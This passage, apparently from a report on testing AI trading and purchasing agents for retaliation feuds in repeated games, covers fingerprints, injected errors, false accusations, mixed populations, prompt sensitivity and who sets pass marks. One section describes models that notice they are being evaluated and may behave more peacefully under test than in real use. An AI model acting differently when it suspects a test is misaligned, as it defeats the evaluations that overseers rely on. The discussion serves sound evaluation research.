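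Fingerprints also show how readily strategies retaliate. In the public goods game, Gemini's collective strategies were on average closest to a rule that cooperates only if all three opponents cooperated in the last round, while Claude's and GPT's were closest to a rule that cooperates if at least one did. But these averages may not describe any particular strategy, because two collective strategies from the same model were typically further apart than two lists of random numbers would be. A firm should therefore fingerprint the strategy it will deploy rather than rely on the model's average.

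Three quarters of the numbers in a fingerprint are for the seventh and last round, so an overall average mostly reflects how a strategy behaves at the end of a game. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated far more than other models' selfish strategies in every round except the last, when they were slightly more likely to defect. Their overall cooperation rate of 14% hides most of that difference. Looking at each round separately would avoid this problem.

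Trying every history also becomes impractical in longer games. With four players and 20 rounds, the last round alone has about 275 billion possible histories. A strategy that behaves well for seven rounds may contain a rule that takes effect in round 15, and the fingerprint won't show it.

In the two-player game, a seven-round fingerprint has only 127 numbers, and it distinguishes policy A from policy B. If the opponent defects and then cooperates, A cooperates in round 3 and B defects. But the fingerprint doesn't reveal the feud, because the opponent's moves are fixed in advance and don't depend on what the strategy does. The strategy also always plays the moves it intended, so none of the numbers shows what it does after its own mistake.

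### Self-play with more and more selfish strategies

Willis and colleagues tested strategies in self-play, where the strategies respond to each other. They filled groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 players with one model's strategies, varied the share of selfish ones, and drew 200 random groups for each mix. They argue that a model's collective strategies should at least do well when they are in the majority, and that welfare should decline gradually as selfish strategies are added.

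Gemini had the best screening result in the public goods game. Its groups did well even when every strategy in them was selfish, because those strategies cooperated so often before the last round. The average fingerprint barely showed this. Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed when the share of collective strategies fell to around 40%, and GPT's mostly selfish groups came close to the worst possible result.

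In the common-pool game, Gemini's groups of four did well whatever the mix of strategies, but its groups of 64 reached only half of the possible welfare even when every strategy was collective. Claude's and GPT's all-collective groups, by contrast, did well at every size. A developer that tested Gemini's strategies only in groups of four would have missed the failure.

Welfare is a better measure for screening than the cooperation rate because groups can cooperate too much. In the collective-risk game, contributions beyond the half that the group needs are wasted. All three models did best with a collective share of about half, and their all-collective groups contributed too much. A pass mark based on the cooperation rate would favor policies that produce this waste.

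Self-play of this kind has two large gaps, because each group contains strategies from only one model and no agent makes mistakes. Policies A and B both earn a perfect 3 per round against their own copies, however long the game lasts.

### Injected errors and forced deviations

The tester injects an error by reversing a move after the policy has chosen it. This is the first test in the sequence that reliably catches policy B, and it requires only one error.

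A feud is also easier to recognise after a single error than during a steady stream of them. The 2025 study reversed 10% of moves at random, so in a two-player game at least one player erred in 19% of rounds. At that rate, a new error often arrives before the players have recovered from the last one, and the average payoff doesn't show whether they would have recovered without further errors. Random errors are still useful for estimating what a policy will earn in a noisy setting. The habit of comparing totals may help explain why random errors hurt Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies so much, though Willis and colleagues did not test this.

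The timing of errors matters too. If both players defect by mistake in the same round, each gets 1, so their totals stay level and two policy B players keep cooperating. A tester who injected only simultaneous errors would therefore pass policy B. A reasonable set of test cases includes an error by one player early in the game, late in the game, and in the middle of a retaliation, as well as an error by both players in the same round.

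A forced deviation against a copy is the same event as a single injected error, but experimenters usually measure something different. Koulouris and Campajola checked whether the punishment by their trading agents outweighed the gain from deviating. Policy B passes that check when the discount factor is above 1/2, because the deviator then loses more in the feud than it gained. B is even better than policy A by this standard, since it deters defection at any discount factor of 1/2 or more, while A needs at least 2/3. A firm that tests only for deterrence might therefore choose B. The test also has to measure how long the players take to return to cooperation.

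The choice of deviator also matters. If the tester uses a script that defects once and then always cooperates, Policy B defects in rounds 2 and 3, gets ahead, and returns to cooperation in round 4, so it looks firm but forgiving. The feud appears only if the deviator can retaliate in turn.

### False accusations

Policy A fails the false-accusation test, in which the tester changes only what one player sees, so that player's record shows a defection when the other player cooperated. An injected error, by contrast, changes what a player does, and both players see the result.

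We assume each player calculates the totals from the moves in its own record. The table lists the accused player's move and total first.

| Round | Real moves | Totals in the accused player's record | Totals in the accuser's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (false record) | C, C | 3–3 | 5–0 |
| 2 | C, D | 3–8 | 5–5 |
| 3 | D, C | 8–8 | 10–5 |
| 4 | C, D | 8–13 | 10–10 |
| 5 | D, C | 13–13 | 15–10 |

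The accuser retaliates in round 2, which settles the matter in its own record. The accused player records this as an unprovoked attack and retaliates in round 3. The two records never agree again, and each player averages 2.5 a round indefinitely. Policy B does worse. From round 3 onwards, both players defect in every round and get 1 each, because neither ever gets ahead in its own record.

After one false accusation, agents playing tit-for-tat against each other take turns defecting forever. Agents playing win-stay lose-shift return to cooperation in round 4, but that policy deters defection only weakly.

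The feud depends on the accuser not noticing that its record is false. It would notice if it could see that it had received 3 points in round 1 instead of 0, but payoffs are seldom that visible outside a game. If the accuser had to make a demand before retaliating, as international law expects of states, the accused agent would have a chance to produce its own log.

Another repair is for both players to clear their totals every 50 rounds, which would end any policy A feud at the next reset. But a rival that knows the schedule could defect in the last round before each reset without facing retaliation. After each repair, the policy needs to be tested again for deterrence as well as recovery.

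### Entry into a mixed population

The most demanding test runs the policy with others it is likely to meet. Policy A recovers from an error in self-play, but not always when it plays tit-for-tat. If the tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, policy A retaliates once, which levels the totals. Tit-for-tat then copies the retaliation, policy A falls behind and retaliates again, and the two take turns retaliating forever. If policy A makes the mistake instead, both are cooperating again by round 3.

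Policy B is again worse. If tit-for-tat makes a mistake, policy B keeps defecting until it gets ahead. But tit-for-tat copies every defection, so the totals stay level and both players defect from round 3 onwards.

The next table gives each policy's average payoff per round in a long game with one early error that either player is equally likely to make.

| Policy | Against policy A | Against policy B | Against tit-for-tat |
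|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 3 | 3 | 2.75 |
| Policy B | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.75 | 2 | 2.5 |

Policy B is harmless in a population of only policy A players. Its feuds start only when it meets another policy B player or a tit-for-tat player.

A real population contains many more policies, and the number of combinations grows quickly. If a model can appear more than once, five models can form 15 pairs and 70 groups of four. Only five of those 70 groups consist of copies of one model. Each model can also run under many different instructions, so testers can't try every combination. They have to choose partners based on which ones the agent will probably meet and which encounters would do the most damage.

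### Why live agents are harder to test

A policy written as code stays the same until somebody changes it, but an agent that chooses each move with a language model may behave differently because of a detail in its prompt.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt described the player as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. When they changed only the layout of the prompt, from a paragraph to a bulleted list, GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often. The largest gap between layouts was about as big for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2. Each condition had 30 runs.

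Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the same payoffs in moral terms made agents more cooperative, while the way the prompt presented past moves made little difference. In experiments with English and Vietnamese prompts, Huynh and colleagues found that the prompt's language sometimes affected play as much as the choice of model did.

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers audit a simulation before drawing conclusions from it. The researcher states the claim, lists the changes that should not affect it, makes those changes, and reports whether the claim still holds. The possible verdicts are robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, and inconclusive. They designed the audit for social science, but it also suits retaliation tests. If an agent forgives an error under one prompt layout and starts a feud under another, the result reflects the prompt more than the agent.

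A firm can reduce the problem by settling on one prompt for its agent and testing exactly that version, but it can't control the prompts of the agents its own will meet. The tester should therefore vary the wording of the partner's prompt even when the firm's own prompt will never change.

Live agents also need many more test runs. One trace shows how a deterministic program responds to a given error, but an agent that randomises might start a feud only occasionally. If 300 independent runs produce no feud, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Even with a rate below 1%, an agent that deals with 10,000 partners could still start dozens of feuds. A full fingerprint would take at least 160,000 model calls, and few firms would pay for that each time they edit a prompt.

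An agent may also behave differently because it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and described the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the post, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily act on it. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring whether it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an automated judge examined the models' internal state and connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour,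 or even in which direction.

Suspecting a test could make an agent retaliate either less or more. It might overlook an injected error to appear peaceful, then punish the same error in real use. It might also attack a partner it thinks is simulated but would have treated more carefully if it had believed the partner was real. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes models that reason about how to respond strategically to a test, which makes the first possibility more worrying for a tester. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Testers should therefore count an unprovoked attack against an agent, and give less credit for peaceful behaviour if the agent suspected a test.

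Testers could estimate the effect by running the same forced deviation in two versions, one obviously artificial and one built from real logs, and comparing how often the agent retaliates in each. If the rates differ, the realistic version is the better guide, though the agent may recognize that version as a test too.

A strong argument for having a model write its policy as code in advance is that the finished program will treat a test and a real exchange alike unless it contains code that distinguishes them. The model may suspect a test while it is writing the program, but a reviewer can look for such code.

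### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act places special obligations on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for them to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter is relevant only to what the Commission calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". Companies may comply in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

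A company that signs the code agrees to carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It must identify the systemic risks, develop scenarios for them, evaluate the model and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must reduce them and assess the model again. It must also keep monitoring the model after release. The assessment should consider the software that people may build the model into, as far as the company can reasonably foresee it. A company could use that provision to assess conflicts between agents.

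But the chapter covers models, not the systems that other firms build with them, and each company sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The chapter therefore gives very little guidance to the firm choosing between policies A and B. That firm probably doesn't provide an advanced model, and a feud between two purchasing agents would hardly count as a systemic risk.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the criteria for releasing an agent should depend on its autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of the field where it will work. It adds that the testing and deployment stage has fewer established technical practices than other stages of an agent's lifecycle. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that testing models or single agents in isolation can't reveal some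 of the effects agents have on each other. It therefore questions whether evidence about the components is valid for the assembled system. Policy B, for example, shows no problem until it interacts with a partner that retaliates.

### Who should set the pass mark

A firm that tests its own agent has the best access to it but usually knows little about the agents it will meet. The firm also has no particular reason to care about harm to others. Suppose it requires an average of at least 2.9 points a round after one early error. In a population where everyone else uses policy A, policy B earns 3 and passes. As more firms adopt policy B, agents using it meet each other more often, and once they make up over a fifth of the population, their average falls below 2.9. Each of these firms could have installed policy B in good faith after testing it only against policy A.

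Whoever can see the whole population is therefore better placed to set the mark. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share. In the first, one organisation controls all the agents, so it can test them together and change any of them. In the second, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet and no central authority governs them.

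The two purchasing agents belong to the second setting. Their supplier runs the service, keeps the log and could require every agent to pass a test before it gets access. The supplier could use a sample of the policies already on its service as test partners, and repeat the test whenever a model update or an influx of new customers changes the mix of policies. It could also refuse requests above the quota, which would give the agents fewer reasons to retaliate.

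A host with this power may favour its own agents, and a marketplace that profits from high prices may favour policies that punish discounts. If the host publishes its test population, firms can tune their policies to it, much as entrants to Axelrod's second tournament wrote programs with tit-for-tat in mind. Keeping the population secret makes it hard for a firm that fails to find out why or contest the result. As a compromise, the host could publish the kinds of test and the pass marks, keep some test partners secret, and let an outside examiner check disputed results.

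The host's idea of good behaviour may also be wrong for everyone else. All the tests in this section reward a quick return to cooperation, which for sellers could mean a quick return to prices that are too high. Two pricing agents that punish a discount and then go back to high prices would pass easily, and their customers would be overcharged. In markets, a competition authority should therefore decide which acts count as defection, even if a platform runs the tests.

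On the open internet, nobody can set a common mark or list the population. A firm can still test its policy against a wide range of partners and judge it by its worst result instead of its average. That result depends on which partners the firm includes. Against tit-for-tat and copies of itself, policy A averages at least 2.5 points a round after a single early error or false accusation, while policy B can fall to 1. If the partners include policy B, policy A can also fall to 1, because one false accusation between an A player and a B player leaves both defecting forever. The firm can also limit how long its agent may retaliate before a person has to approve more. This would weaken deterrence somewhat, but the agent could no longer continue a feud indefinitely without approval.
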